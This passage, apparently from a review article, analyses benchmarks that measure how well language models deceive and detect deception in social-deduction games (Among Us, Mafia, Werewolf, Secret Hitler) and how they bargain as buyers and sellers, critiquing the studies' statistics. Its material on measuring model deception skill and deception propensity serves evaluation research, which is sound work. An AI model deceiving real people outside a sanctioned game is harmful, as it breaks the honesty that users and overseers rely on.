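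The general warning about win rates is sound. In the test of GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort, three of the model's five wins came from reaching the time limit. But an impostor can deceive other players and still get a negative deception score, because suspicion of a real impostor should rise on average whenever a discussion contains useful information.

Suppose a crewmate gives a player a 30% chance of being an impostor, and the discussion is equally likely to move this to 50% or 10%. If the crewmate's probabilities are accurate, half of the players rated 50% are impostors, and so are a tenth of those rated 10%. Five out of six impostors are therefore rated 50%, and the average suspicion of an impostor rises from 30% to about 43%. This gives a deception score of −0.13, well within the range that Mirakhor observed.

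The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let p be an accurate probability before the discussion and q the probability after it. Among players who really are impostors, the average of q is

E[q²] / p

Because the average of q over all players is p, E[q²] is at least p², and this expression is at least p. A skilled impostor may keep suspicion from rising much without making it fall. To measure that skill, an experimenter would have to compare the rise with what would have happened if the impostor had stayed silent or a weaker model had taken its place.

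The score also reflects the whole discussion, not only what the impostor says, so a crewmate who saw the killing can raise suspicion however well the impostor lies. It doesn't reward deception before the meeting, since an impostor that has already avoided suspicion by faking tasks starts with a low level of suspicion, which has more room to rise than to fall.

The harness makes the impostor's own skill even harder to isolate, because the software supplies some of the lies and exposes others. After a kill, it chooses an alibi for the impostor, and before each meeting it offers three kinds of lie based on the map and the players' positions. It rejects statements in which the impostor incriminates itself. It also checks players' claims against its records and can add the words "LIE DETECTED" to listeners' prompts. Mirakhor introduced these features to stop impostors from confessing and crewmates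 from inventing evidence. With the statement check switched on, the share of impostors' statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%.

The contrast between correlations of 0.81 and 0.22 is also uncertain. Both use ratings based on raw win rates, but cross-play among the 20 models covered only 74 of the 380 possible match-ups between different models, so a model's win rate partly reflects which opponents it faced. Bradley–Terry ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength, have correlations of 0.44 with detection and 0.19 with deception, but 20 models are too few to establish that these two figures differ.

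Mirakhor gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation of 0.22, based on resampling meetings. This interval reflects uncertainty about these models' scores, but not the chance involved in testing only 20 of them. Treating the models as the sample widens it to about −0.25 to 0.60, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

The detection scores also do not support Mirakhor's description of detection as "solved". A crewmate that gave every player a 50% chance of being an impostor would score 0.75. The 21 models scored between 0.761 and 0.857 in self-play. In games with four crewmates and two impostors, they averaged 0.749, no better than answering 50% every time.

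It is also unclear how far the stated beliefs can be trusted. Mirakhor finds that stated probabilities in cross-play matched actual frequencies to within about two percentage points. But only 2% to 6% of those predictions concerned impostors, even though the rules make impostors at least a fifth of the players a crewmate has to judge. A model that nearly always answered zero could therefore look accurate. In self-play, where the share of impostors is close to what the rules imply, the average error was about 11 points.

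### A trade-off that self-play can create

Mirakhor also reports that models with better detection scores did worse as impostors, which would be evidence of a trade-off between the roles. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports a correlation of −0.62 for 11 models in the text, −0.62 for 21 models in a figure caption, and −0.48 for 21 models in a table. Recalculating from the 21 models' listed scores also gives −0.48.

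Whatever its size, this correlation comes from self-play, where a model that is good at detecting impostors has to hide from crewmates that are equally good at it. Its poor survival as an impostor may therefore be due entirely to its opponents. The problem is most extreme for win rates, because every game a model wins as the crew in self-play is also a game it loses as the impostors. Each model's two win rates therefore add up to 100%, and the correlation between them across models is exactly −1.

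The attack–defence model shows how large an effect to expect. Success as an impostor in self-play depends on a − d, the gap between a model's impostor and crewmate skills. If the two skills have the same spread across models and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between this gap and d is

−√((1 − ρ)/2)

If the two skills are unrelated (ρ = 0), self-play produces a correlation of −0.71. A correlation of −0.48 corresponds to ρ = 0.54, which means good impostors tend to be good crewmates. Even −0.62 corresponds to a weakly positive ρ of 0.23. These conversions are rough, because Mirakhor's survival measure is not a log-odds of winning and all the scores contain noise. But they do show that the negative correlation is not evidence of a trade-off between the skills.

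Self-play can also make deception look more important than it is. There, impostor win rates and deception scores correlate at 0.65, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as essentially flat. Crewmates that are weak detectors lose to impostors more often and learn less from discussion, so their suspicion rises less. Both effects could occur even if every model lied equally well. Cross-play separates the impostor's skill from the crew's, so its correlation of 0.22, though uncertain, is more informative than either self-play result.

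### Why most pairs flipped

Mirakhor's other argument against a single rating is that one number per model cannot represent what the thesis calls "role-flip" pairs. In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played in both directions, the crew side won more often whichever model played it, so each model beat the other as the crew and lost to it as the impostors.

Models X and Y in the earlier example had the same pattern, and role advantage alone explained it. One rating per model is enough to produce this pattern if the system adds a single number for the crew's advantage. The crew then wins whichever model plays it, as long as that advantage exceeds the difference in skill. Crews won about 73% of cross-play games on average over the four sizes of game, which makes their advantage roughly 0.97 in log-odds, or 170 Elo points. Any two models closer in skill than that will each beat the other when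 playing crew. If skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 115 Elo points, 70% of pairs will be that close, the same share as 26 out of 37.

We would therefore expect these flips if every model were equally good in both roles and the rules favoured the crew. The rules clearly mattered, since crews in self-play won 94% of games with four crewmates and one impostor, but only 46% with two impostors.

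Mirakhor's correlation tables relate each model's crewmate rating to its behaviour as a crewmate, and its impostor rating to its behaviour as an impostor. They do not compare the two ratings with each other, which would show any rank reversals. The correlation between the two ratings in cross-play, adjusted for opponents, would be the counterpart of the 0.71 that Ahn and colleagues found. Voting seems to matter more than tasks in Mirakhor's game, since the crews with the highest ratings tended to vote together and to score lower on the measure that combines task progress with survival.

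## Do Mafia, Werewolf and lie-detection games separate deceiving from detecting?

Players can win *Among Us* by killing unseen or finishing tasks, which hides how well they lie and spot lies. Mafia, Werewolf and similar games consist mostly of talk, so wins should reveal more about those two skills. The most detailed evidence comes from a four-player version of Mafia, where good deceivers were usually good detectors too. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which deceived about as well as the strongest models tested but detected no better than the weakest. In Werewolf, the ranking of Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 relative to each other reversed between the roles, but they played far too few games to confirm the reversal.

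### A game with one lie and one deciding vote

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single debate. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager, and the detective always investigates the mafioso and learns who it is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The town wins if it arrests the mafioso.

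The detective has to reveal what it knows, the mafioso has to deny it, and the villager has to decide which of them to believe. Because the mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, the villager's vote usually settles the game. Costa and Vicente give each model one number for each job: m for deception as the mafioso, d for disclosure as the detective and v for detection as the villager. If p is the mafia's chance of winning, its log-odds are

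logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The formula follows from three assumptions:

- The mafioso and the detective affect the result only through the difference m − d.
- If m = d, the villager votes at random and the mafia wins half the time.
- If v = 0, the villager also votes at random, whatever m and d are.

To see why, we can write x for m − d and approximate the log-odds to second order, using a constant and terms in v, x, v², vx and x². The second assumption rules out the constant, v and v², because they would remain when x = 0. The third rules out x and x², because they would remain when v = 0. That leaves vx, whose coefficient can be absorbed into the choice of units. The approximation is best when the mafioso and the detective are closely matched.

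In this formula, v measures how strongly a villager responds to the more convincing speaker, which is not quite the same as accuracy. If m − d = −1, the mafia wins 27% of games against a villager with v = 1 and 12% against one with v = 2. If m − d = 1, the more sensitive villager does worse, with the mafia winning 73% of games when v = 1 and 88% when v = 2. Sensitivity helped villagers in the experiments because detectives were usually more convincing, and the mafia won only 35% of all games.

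A model's m and d cannot be compared directly because the formula has no separate term for role advantage, so d includes any benefit a detective gets from having the truth on its side.

### Predicting games that nobody played

Ten models can fill the three roles in 1,000 ways. Costa and Vicente tested 140 of these line-ups, each with one model in at least two roles, and ran 100 games per line-up, or 14,000 in total. To test deception, for example, they had each of the ten models play the mafioso against each of five reference models, which played both the detective and the villager. Every model therefore faced the same opponents, which a fair test for reversals requires.

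The formula can use these results to predict a new line-up, such as DeepSeek V3.1 as the mafioso, GPT-5 Mini as the detective and GPT-4.1 Mini as the villager. The study has results for three related line-ups with the same villager:

| Mafioso | Detective | Mafia wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 58% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 25% | −1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 37% | −0.53 |

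Adding the top two log-odds and subtracting the bottom one cancels GPT-4.1 Mini's m and d. The result is about −0.25, so the mafia should win 44% of the time. With Grok 3 Mini as the villager, the same method gives 13%. These are rough estimates because each uses only 300 games, while the full analysis fits all 14,000 at once.

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente repeatedly set aside a fifth of the 140 line-ups and predicted their results from the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, 76.6% lower than a simple baseline's 0.0312. A typical prediction missed by about 8.5 percentage points, while chance alone would produce misses of about 4 points over 100 games. The largest errors were for line-ups where the formula predicted a high chance of a mafia win.

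Costa and Vicente say their baseline always predicts 50%, but their win counts suggest that the baseline they used was harder to beat. Always predicting 50% would score about 0.052, while always predicting the mafia's average of 35% would score about 0.031. However, they didn't test any line-up of three different models, like the one in the example, so the formula's accuracy there is unknown.

### Which models deceived and detected best

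The win rates below come from the study's raw counts, with 500 games per model in each role.

| Model | Mafioso (deceives) | Villager (detects) | Detective (discloses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
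| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

Costa and Vicente found that Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, with an accuracy of 85.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 the worst, at 50.6%. The models' win rates were slightly different, at 83.6% and 54.4%. One possible reason is that a villager can vote wrongly and still win, because if all three players vote for different people, the game picks one of them at random. In one game, after the detective named the mafioso, Sonnet 4 replied that it was leaning towards believing the detective, but then voted to arrest the detective.

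Across the ten models, win rates as mafioso and villager correlate at 0.63, close to the 0.71 that Ahn and colleagues found in their Minecraft version of *Among Us*. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0 to 0.90. Of the 45 pairs of models, 14 change order between the two roles, about as many as would be expected from a correlation of 0.63.

Sonnet 4 appears in seven of those 14 pairs. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.79. But none of the 14 pairs has a statistically significant gap in both roles. For instance, Sonnet 4's win rate was 16 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's as the mafioso, but less than 2 points lower as the villager.

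Sonnet 4 was much stronger at deceiving than at detecting, relative to other models. It scored within 2 points of Claude Opus 4.1 as the mafioso but 17 points behind it as the villager. Judging its ability to deceive from its ability to detect would have grouped it with far weaker deceivers.

Disclosing information is a separate skill from deceiving and detecting. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective but ranked sixth in both other roles. It revealed what it knew in the opening round of 99.8% of its games as detective, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games. Most versions of Mafia and Werewolf combine disclosure and detection in one score for the villagers' side, so a low score could mean that a model fails to spot liars or fails to share what it knows.

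Detection also depended on which model was talking, more than the formula allows, so a single number for detection can't fully describe it. When GPT-5 Mini played both the mafioso and the detective, Grok 3 Mini won 98% of its games as villager and Opus 4.1 won 93%. When Mistral 7B played both, Grok still won 70%, which implies that the detective was the more convincing speaker. Based on its results with the other speakers, Opus should have won about 60% of these games, but it won only 43%.

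How models rank at deception also depends on the prompt. Costa and Vicente replaced their roughly 800-word prompt with 12 words plus the player's memory of the game, then repeated the deception tests. The models' deception scores under the two prompts correlated at only about 0.5 ± 0.2. Changing the prompt therefore changed the models' ranking about as much as switching from deception to detection did under the original prompt.

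### Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 in Werewolf

Foaster's version of Werewolf has two wolves and four villagers. One villager is the Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and another is the Witch, who has one potion to save a life and one to kill. The players also elect a mayor, who breaks ties. One model controls both wolves and another controls the whole village, so the results do not depend on random teammates.

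Kimi-K2's 34-point lead over Grok-4 as a wolf amounts to about five percentage points in win rate, a difference that would take roughly 1,560 games per model to detect reliably. Each model played only about 30 to 45 games per role across all its opponents, because each pair of models played ten matches, five with each model as the wolves.

With so few games, the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is more than 20 percentage points. If Kimi-K2 had a true advantage of five percentage points as a wolf, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been only about 7%. Grok-4's 221-point lead as a villager is probably real, but there is only weak evidence that Kimi-K2 is the better wolf.

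Kimi-K2's and Grok-4's ratings also seem to come from different versions of the leaderboard. Foaster began with seven models, including Kimi-K2, and added Grok-4 later. The original seven models' wolf and villager ratings average exactly 1200, as they would if those models had started at 1200 and exchanged points only with each other. Including Grok-4's two ratings raises the average to 1203. Kimi-K2's ratings therefore probably date from before Grok-4 was added. The comparison could still be fair if Foaster placed Grok-4 on the existing scale, but the possible difference in versions is another reason to be cautious about a 34-point gap.

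A comparison within the original seven models avoids this problem. Kimi-K2 led Qwen3-235B by 91 points as a wolf and trailed it by 183 as a villager, a clearer reversal than the one with Grok-4. But detecting the wolf gap reliably would take about 230 games per model, and each of the original seven had played about 30.

Across the ten models that Foaster rated, wolf and villager ratings have a correlation of 0.70. That correlation depends almost entirely on GPT-5, the best in both roles, and GPT-OSS-120B, the worst in both. Among the other eight, it is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The tournament could identify models that were very good or very bad in both roles, but it could not reliably rank those in between.

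Foaster also measured how often the village eliminated one of its own while a model played the wolves. On the first day, this happened in about 93% of GPT-5's games, 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 53% of Kimi-K2's, and less often for the other four models. If villagers voted at random with five or six players alive, they would eliminate a villager 60% or 67% of the time, respectively. Only GPT-5 clearly beat that, so with most models as wolves, the discussion seems to have helped the village at least as much as it helped the wolves.

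GPT-5's figure may flatter it, because its wolves never faced GPT-5 villagers, the best defenders in the tournament. All the other wolves did.

### Winning and hiding in Secret Hitler

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) measured detection and concealment separately from winning in the board game Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and a player in the role of Hitler, who know each other's identities. The players repeatedly elect a president and a chancellor, who secretly choose between liberal and fascist policies. Liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed.

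Each model had the same four rule-based programs as opponents. The last column shows how often a model playing a liberal correctly named the other players' roles when asked in private.

| Model | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler | Roles identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill 70B | 50% | 59% | 97% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 50% | 48% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 33% | 85% | 36% |
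| Gemma 3 12B | 41% | 24% | 80% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 44% | 86% | 30% |

The two reasoning models, R1 Distill 70B and Qwen 3 32B, ranked first and second in every role. The smaller Gemma model won more often than the larger one as a liberal but less often as a fascist. But Bauer guarantees only 100 games per model, and a model plays the fascist in about a fifth of them. With 20 games, the margin of error on a single win rate is about 22 percentage points.

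Winning as a fascist did not depend much on lying well, either. The rule-based opponents used a language model to write their chat messages, but they based other players' reputation scores on actions, such as the policies those players passed, rather than on what they said in chat. The fascist win rates therefore mainly measure how well a model voted and chose policies. Bauer attributes the high win rates as Hitler to the models' agreeable behaviour, since Hitler mostly needs to seem trustworthy enough to be elected.

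Bauer measured concealment by having Llama 3.3 70B read a player's messages and actions after each round and guess the player's role. A player scored well if the guess was wrong or "unknown". The reasoning models were best at identifying other players but worse than Llama 3.3 70B at hiding their own roles.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a trade-off between detecting and deceiving, but a software problem may explain part of it. Private reasoning sometimes leaked into the public chat, especially from Qwen 3 32B, either because the model included it in its message or the software cut the reasoning off before its end marker. Leaking its plans makes a model a poor deceiver in that set-up, but it could do much better once the leak is fixed. The judge was also one of the five models tested, and it may have read its own writing style differently from the others'.

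The harness also affected win rates differently by role. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before acting lowered its win rate by 8 percentage points as a liberal and 23 as a fascist. Without that instruction or the other aids Bauer tested, it won 55% of its games as a fascist, more than Qwen 3 32B won in the main comparison.

### Scoring the lies themselves

A simpler way to separate the two skills is to test them without the rest of the game. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* turns the party game *Two Truths and One Lie* into a tournament in which one model writes two true statements and a false one, and another has to find the lie. Every model does both jobs. Its LieScore reflects how hard its lies are to detect, and its DetectScore reflects how reliably it finds other models' lies.

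This fits the attack–defence model well, with lying as attack and detection as defence. No teammates, votes or tasks complicate the result, and a detector that guesses will be right a third of the time. The benchmark produces a table of every liar against every detector, which could show whether the best liar depends on the detector.

Knowledge could still link the two scores. A model that has knowledge of obscure facts can write a plausible lie about them and also spot another model's mistake, without being especially good at deceiving or judging. Errors could distort the scores too. If one of a model's "true" statements is mistakenly false, there are two false statements, and a detector that picks the unintended one would lose the point. Comparing rankings across topics, as the paper proposes, would help show how much of the result comes from knowledge.

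*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues) keeps the full game of Werewolf but scores each statement. Speakers report whether they were being honest, and the other players judge whether the statement was deceptive. In 100 games with 7,230 statements, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The other players' overall accuracy was about 52%, and 71–73% of their accusations were correct.

Those last two figures probably cover different sets of statements. If they covered the same set, at least 48% of the statements would have to be deceptive, which is hard to reconcile with wolves deceiving in only 31% of their turns. Listeners judged individual statements poorly, but they did learn something from longer discussions. Their average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% as the games went on, while suspicion of villagers settled at around 44–46%.

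Agarwal and colleagues conclude that language models deceive convincingly but are weak at detecting deception. The 31% figure cannot support the claim that they deceive convincingly, because it measures how often wolves tried to deceive, not how often they succeeded. The results also don't establish whether the models that deceived best were the best detectors, because they describe the players as a group.

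*Four Bridges: Measuring Deception Propensity in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) is about how readily models deceive, which is different from how well they deceive. A model that is reluctant to lie may score low on such a test and still lie skillfully when a game like Mafia or Werewolf instructs it to. A ranking by propensity therefore cannot replace a ranking by deceiving skill when comparing the two roles.

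Most of the role-by-role results here come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The Werewolf tournament run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues is more recent and used models available in February 2026. Its method estimates each model's skill separately as werewolf, Seer, doctor and ordinary villager. Separating the Seer from the ordinary villager is useful because the Seer, like the detective in Mini-Mafia, has to get others to believe what it knows, while an ordinary villager has to work out whom to believe.

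*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), which reports training experiments, similarly distinguishes social reading (inferring hidden facts from other players' behaviour) from social influence (shaping their beliefs and decisions). Rewarding models for winning did not reliably make them better at social deduction games in general. The gains were largest in games with structured feedback on procedure, and weaker and less consistent in games built around eliminating players or interpreting clues. A higher win rate after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved at either skill, so the researchers also tested reading and influence separately in Avalon and One Night Werewolf.

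## Do models that sell well also buy well?

Models that sell well usually buy well too. In the largest test that gave every model the same opponent, 13 models ranked in similar orders as sellers and as buyers. The clearest exception is in a supply-chain negotiation, where Qwen3-Max took a larger share than GPT-5.2 when buying and a much smaller one when selling. Those gaps are not due to luck, but Qwen3-Max's lead as a buyer may disappear if time spent haggling counts against a model.

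### How a price divides the surplus

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a lamp and a buyer will pay no more than $60. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side usually knows only its own. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $20 gap is the surplus, and the price decides who gets it. At $55, the seller gains $15 and the buyer $5. In general,

seller's share = (price − seller's minimum) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

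and the buyer gets the rest. At a price outside the range, one side loses money and the other gains more than the whole surplus.

If the two sides fail to agree, both get nothing, so a stubborn seller can do very well on the deals it closes and still earn less overall than a flexible one. Evaluators have to choose whether to average a model's share over closed deals only or over every negotiation in which a deal was possible, and the choice can change the ranking.

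### An apparent reversal in the buy-sell game

In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 was the best buyer, but all the models sold at similar prices. This was an early hint that the roles differ, but it is not a reversal, because the sellers were too close to rank clearly and compare with the buyers.

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same games to test whether models bargain differently in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They paired four older models in every combination and ran 30 games per language for each assignment of roles. In the English buy-sell games, buyers won an average of 12.9 of the 20 units of surplus and sellers won 7.1.

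In English, GPT-4o won 19.1 to 20.0 units as a seller, depending on its opponent, while GPT-3.5 won only 0.2 to 0.9. Sinha and colleagues credit GPT-3.5 with "extreme advantages" of 26.5 to 28.1 units as a buyer. If that were right, GPT-3.5 would be the best buyer despite being the worst seller.

The Gujarati figures show what went wrong. GPT-3.5 has a seller advantage of −2.0 to −0.4 and a buyer advantage of 20.4 to 22.0. The two sides' gains in any game must add up to 20, and subtracting the first range from 20 gives exactly the second. It therefore seems that both ranges describe the same games, in which GPT-3.5 was the seller, and that its "buyer advantage" is what its opponents gained.

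The English figures do not add up in the same way. If the buyer gained 26.5 to 28.1, the seller would lose 6.5 to 8.1, not gain 0.2 to 0.9, so at least one range is probably mislabelled. GPT-3.5 also cannot have gained that much as a buyer against every opponent, because one of the sellers it faced, GPT-4o, kept an average of at least 19.1 of the 20 units against each buyer. That left GPT-3.5 with an average of at most 0.9.

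The study therefore shows a large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as sellers, but no reversal. The gap narrowed in Gujarati, where GPT-4o won 13.3 to 16.5 units as a seller. But averaged over all models, Sinha and colleagues found that language did not significantly affect how buyers and sellers divided the surplus.

### Thirteen models against the same counterpart

A fixed opponent makes the two roles much easier to compare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built one for a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Their simulated counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and an attitude ranging from conciliatory to aggressive. Fixed rules, with some randomness, determine its offers and decisions, and a language model only puts them into words.

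Each of the 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of them, no deal was possible because the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. That left each model with 600 negotiations in each role where a deal was possible. The table below gives each model's average share of the surplus in those negotiations, counting failed deals as zero. The shares are calculated from the overall scores and role gaps that Zhang and colleagues report.

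| Model | Share as seller | Share as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 63.4% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
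| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7% | 22.2% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini took a larger share as a seller than as a buyer. The median gap was about three percentage points. Most of this advantage is common to the models, so it does not change their order. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the advantage arose because models expect sellers to ask for high prices or because of how the permitted price range limits opening offers. Sellers do not have an advantage in every game, as the English results of Sinha and colleagues show.

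Models that sold well usually bought well too, at least against this counterpart. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95 for 13 models. Without GPT-4o-mini, which came last in both roles, the correlation is 0.78. Of the 78 pairs of models, 13 change order between selling and buying, close to the 14 or so expected from a correlation of 0.83.

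GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 are the only pair whose gaps both exceed the margin of error of about three percentage points. GPT-5.5 led by 4.1 points as a seller and trailed by 3.1 as a buyer. Neither gap would be statistically significant after correcting for the 78 pairs compared, so this reversal needs a new test.

For another pair of models, the reversal depends on whether the score includes deals that failed to close. GLM-5.1 took a slightly larger share than Claude Opus 4.6 as a buyer and a smaller one as a seller. But GLM-5.1 closed only 90% of its feasible deals as a seller, compared with 100% as a buyer. On the deals they closed as sellers, GLM-5.1 took about 78% of the surplus and Opus 4.6 about 75%. Counting only completed deals therefore puts GLM-5.1 ahead in both roles.

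### Does bargaining style change with the role?

Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles, based on how their offers move, how often the counterpart accepts them and how much of the surplus the models keep. Claude Opus 4.6 anchors and holds, meaning it opens with a demanding price and concedes slowly. In one negotiation, its minimum as the seller was 49.6 and the buyer's maximum was 82.6. It asked for 88, then 83, and sold at 79, taking 89% of the surplus.

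Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro also starts high but concedes quickly. When it made the opening offer as a seller, its negotiations lasted 2.1 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for GLM-5.1. GPT-4o-mini often refuses to bargain. In one example it asked for 90, above the buyer's maximum of 51.6, and walked away after a single counter-offer, even though its own minimum was 30.9.

The example that Zhang and colleagues give of GPT-5.4 as an "accepter" is less convincing. GPT-5.4 took all of the surplus in that sale, since it sold at 29.72 when its minimum was 17.8 and the buyer's maximum was 29.7. They describe it as drifting down from 55 and keeping almost none of the surplus, but a long series of concessions does not by itself show that a seller did badly.

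Zhang and colleagues report that no model changes style between buying and selling, but Claude Opus 4.7 appears to be an exception by their own numerical boundaries. The anchor-and-hold group has a minimum average share of 64% per deal. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 74% as a seller but only 61% as a buyer, so it would fall outside the group as a buyer if the researchers classified each role separately.

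A model's ranking can change between selling and buying even if it bargains the same way in both roles, because its style may earn a larger share in one role than in the other. The three models whose share per deal rose most when they sold also opened with the highest asking prices.

### Qwen3-Max as a buyer and as a seller

The strongest evidence of a reversal comes from a more complicated negotiation in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), where models bargained over both the quantity of a product and the total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

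If average demand is 40 and the buyer orders 40 units, it can expect to sell about 36, because demand will sometimes fall short. Those sales bring in about $2,161. The units cost $1,200 to make, so the surplus is $961, and a payment of $1,680 would split it almost evenly.

This arithmetic makes buying harder than selling. The seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, but the buyer has to estimate uncertain sales. In one game a buyer offered $2,400 for those 40 units and wrote that the price left it a small profit, but its expected result was a loss of $239. When models played against copies of themselves, 5.1% of deals lost money for the buyer and 1.4% for the seller. Almost all of these losing deals involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that did not reason before answering.

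In the same self-play games, buyers took 52.7% to 91.4% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 44.3% to 53.9% with Google's Gemini models and 37.9% to 41.9% with OpenAI's models. The 91.4% came from Qwen3-Max. Because Qwen3-Max played both sides, that result could reflect strong buying, weak selling or both.

Liang and Xu also paired the three providers' flagship models with each other, with 240 negotiations for each combination of seller and buyer. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus. The diagonal comes from self-play, where the same model sells and buys.

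| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Each row shows one seller against all three buyers. Qwen3-Max took the most from every seller, and GPT-5.2 took the least. Each column shows one buyer against all three sellers, and every buyer took far more from Qwen3-Max than from the other two. Qwen3-Max was therefore both the best buyer and the worst seller, which explains its lopsided result against itself.

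GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max both bargained against Gemini-3-Pro. As buyers, Qwen3-Max took 61.2% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 took 43.0%. As sellers, GPT-5.2 kept 45.7% and Qwen3-Max kept only 21.0%. The margin of error on each gap, calculated from the study's significance tests, is three to four percentage points. Relative to their margins of error, both gaps are many times larger than those in most of the hidden-role games. With only three pairs of models to search, this reversal in ranking is also less likely to be a chance finding.

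The reversal also appears in dollar earnings. When buying from Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max earned $957 per deal and GPT-5.2 earned $691. When selling to Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max earned $315 and GPT-5.2 earned $711.

The ranking of Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max also reverses between selling and buying against their common opponent, GPT-5.2, but the evidence is weaker. Gemini-3-Pro was clearly the better seller, while Qwen3-Max led as a buyer by only 4.8 points, about the margin of error.

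Liang and Xu reach a different conclusion about buyers because they average each model's results over the two other flagships. On that measure Gemini-3-Pro is the best buyer, with 66.7% of the surplus, compared with about 60% for Qwen3-Max. But the average favors Gemini-3-Pro because it includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max bought from the two stronger ones.

The models' private reasoning may explain the weak selling. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to respond passively with a price slightly above cost, which gave the buyer most of the surplus (the difference between the cost and what the buyer can earn). Gemini-3-Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. These descriptions of how the models bargained don't establish what caused the result.

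### When haggling has a cost

Qwen3-Max led as a buyer, but its negotiations took longer. Its purchases from Gemini-3-Pro lasted 4.7 rounds on average, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.2. The prompts stated that both sides' gains would shrink with every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a $100 gain agreed in the third round is worth $81, and lower factors represent less patience.

After discounting, the two sides together kept 51.8% of the maximum surplus when Qwen3-Max bought from Gemini-3-Pro and 73.2% when GPT-5.2 did. If discounting didn't change the buyer's share of the total, Qwen3-Max gained about 32% of the maximum and GPT-5.2 about 31%. The same calculation for their sales to Gemini-3-Pro gives GPT-5.2 29% and Qwen3-Max 15%. GPT-5.2 would then roughly match Qwen3-Max as a buyer and beat it as a seller, so their ranking would no longer clearly reverse between the two roles.

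This estimate is rough because the two sides often had different discount factors. Whether to use it depends on how much delay costs in practice. Liang and Xu treat discounting mainly as a stress test, since a round between two models takes seconds. A company that cares only about the final price would see a reversal between these models, but one that loses money while it waits might not.

The patience written into the prompt also affected the split more than the choice of model did. In games between flagship models, buyers took 80.6% of the surplus when the prompt made the buyer patient and the seller impatient, and 46.1% when it made the buyer very impatient and the seller patient. Models still differed as buyers in the weaker position, where Qwen3-Max averaged 53% and GPT-5.2 averaged 35%, although they faced partly different sellers.

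The differences between providers remained when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers in self-play, so persuasive language cannot be their only cause. But some individual models' results did change. For example, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without conversation.

### How far the reversal generalises

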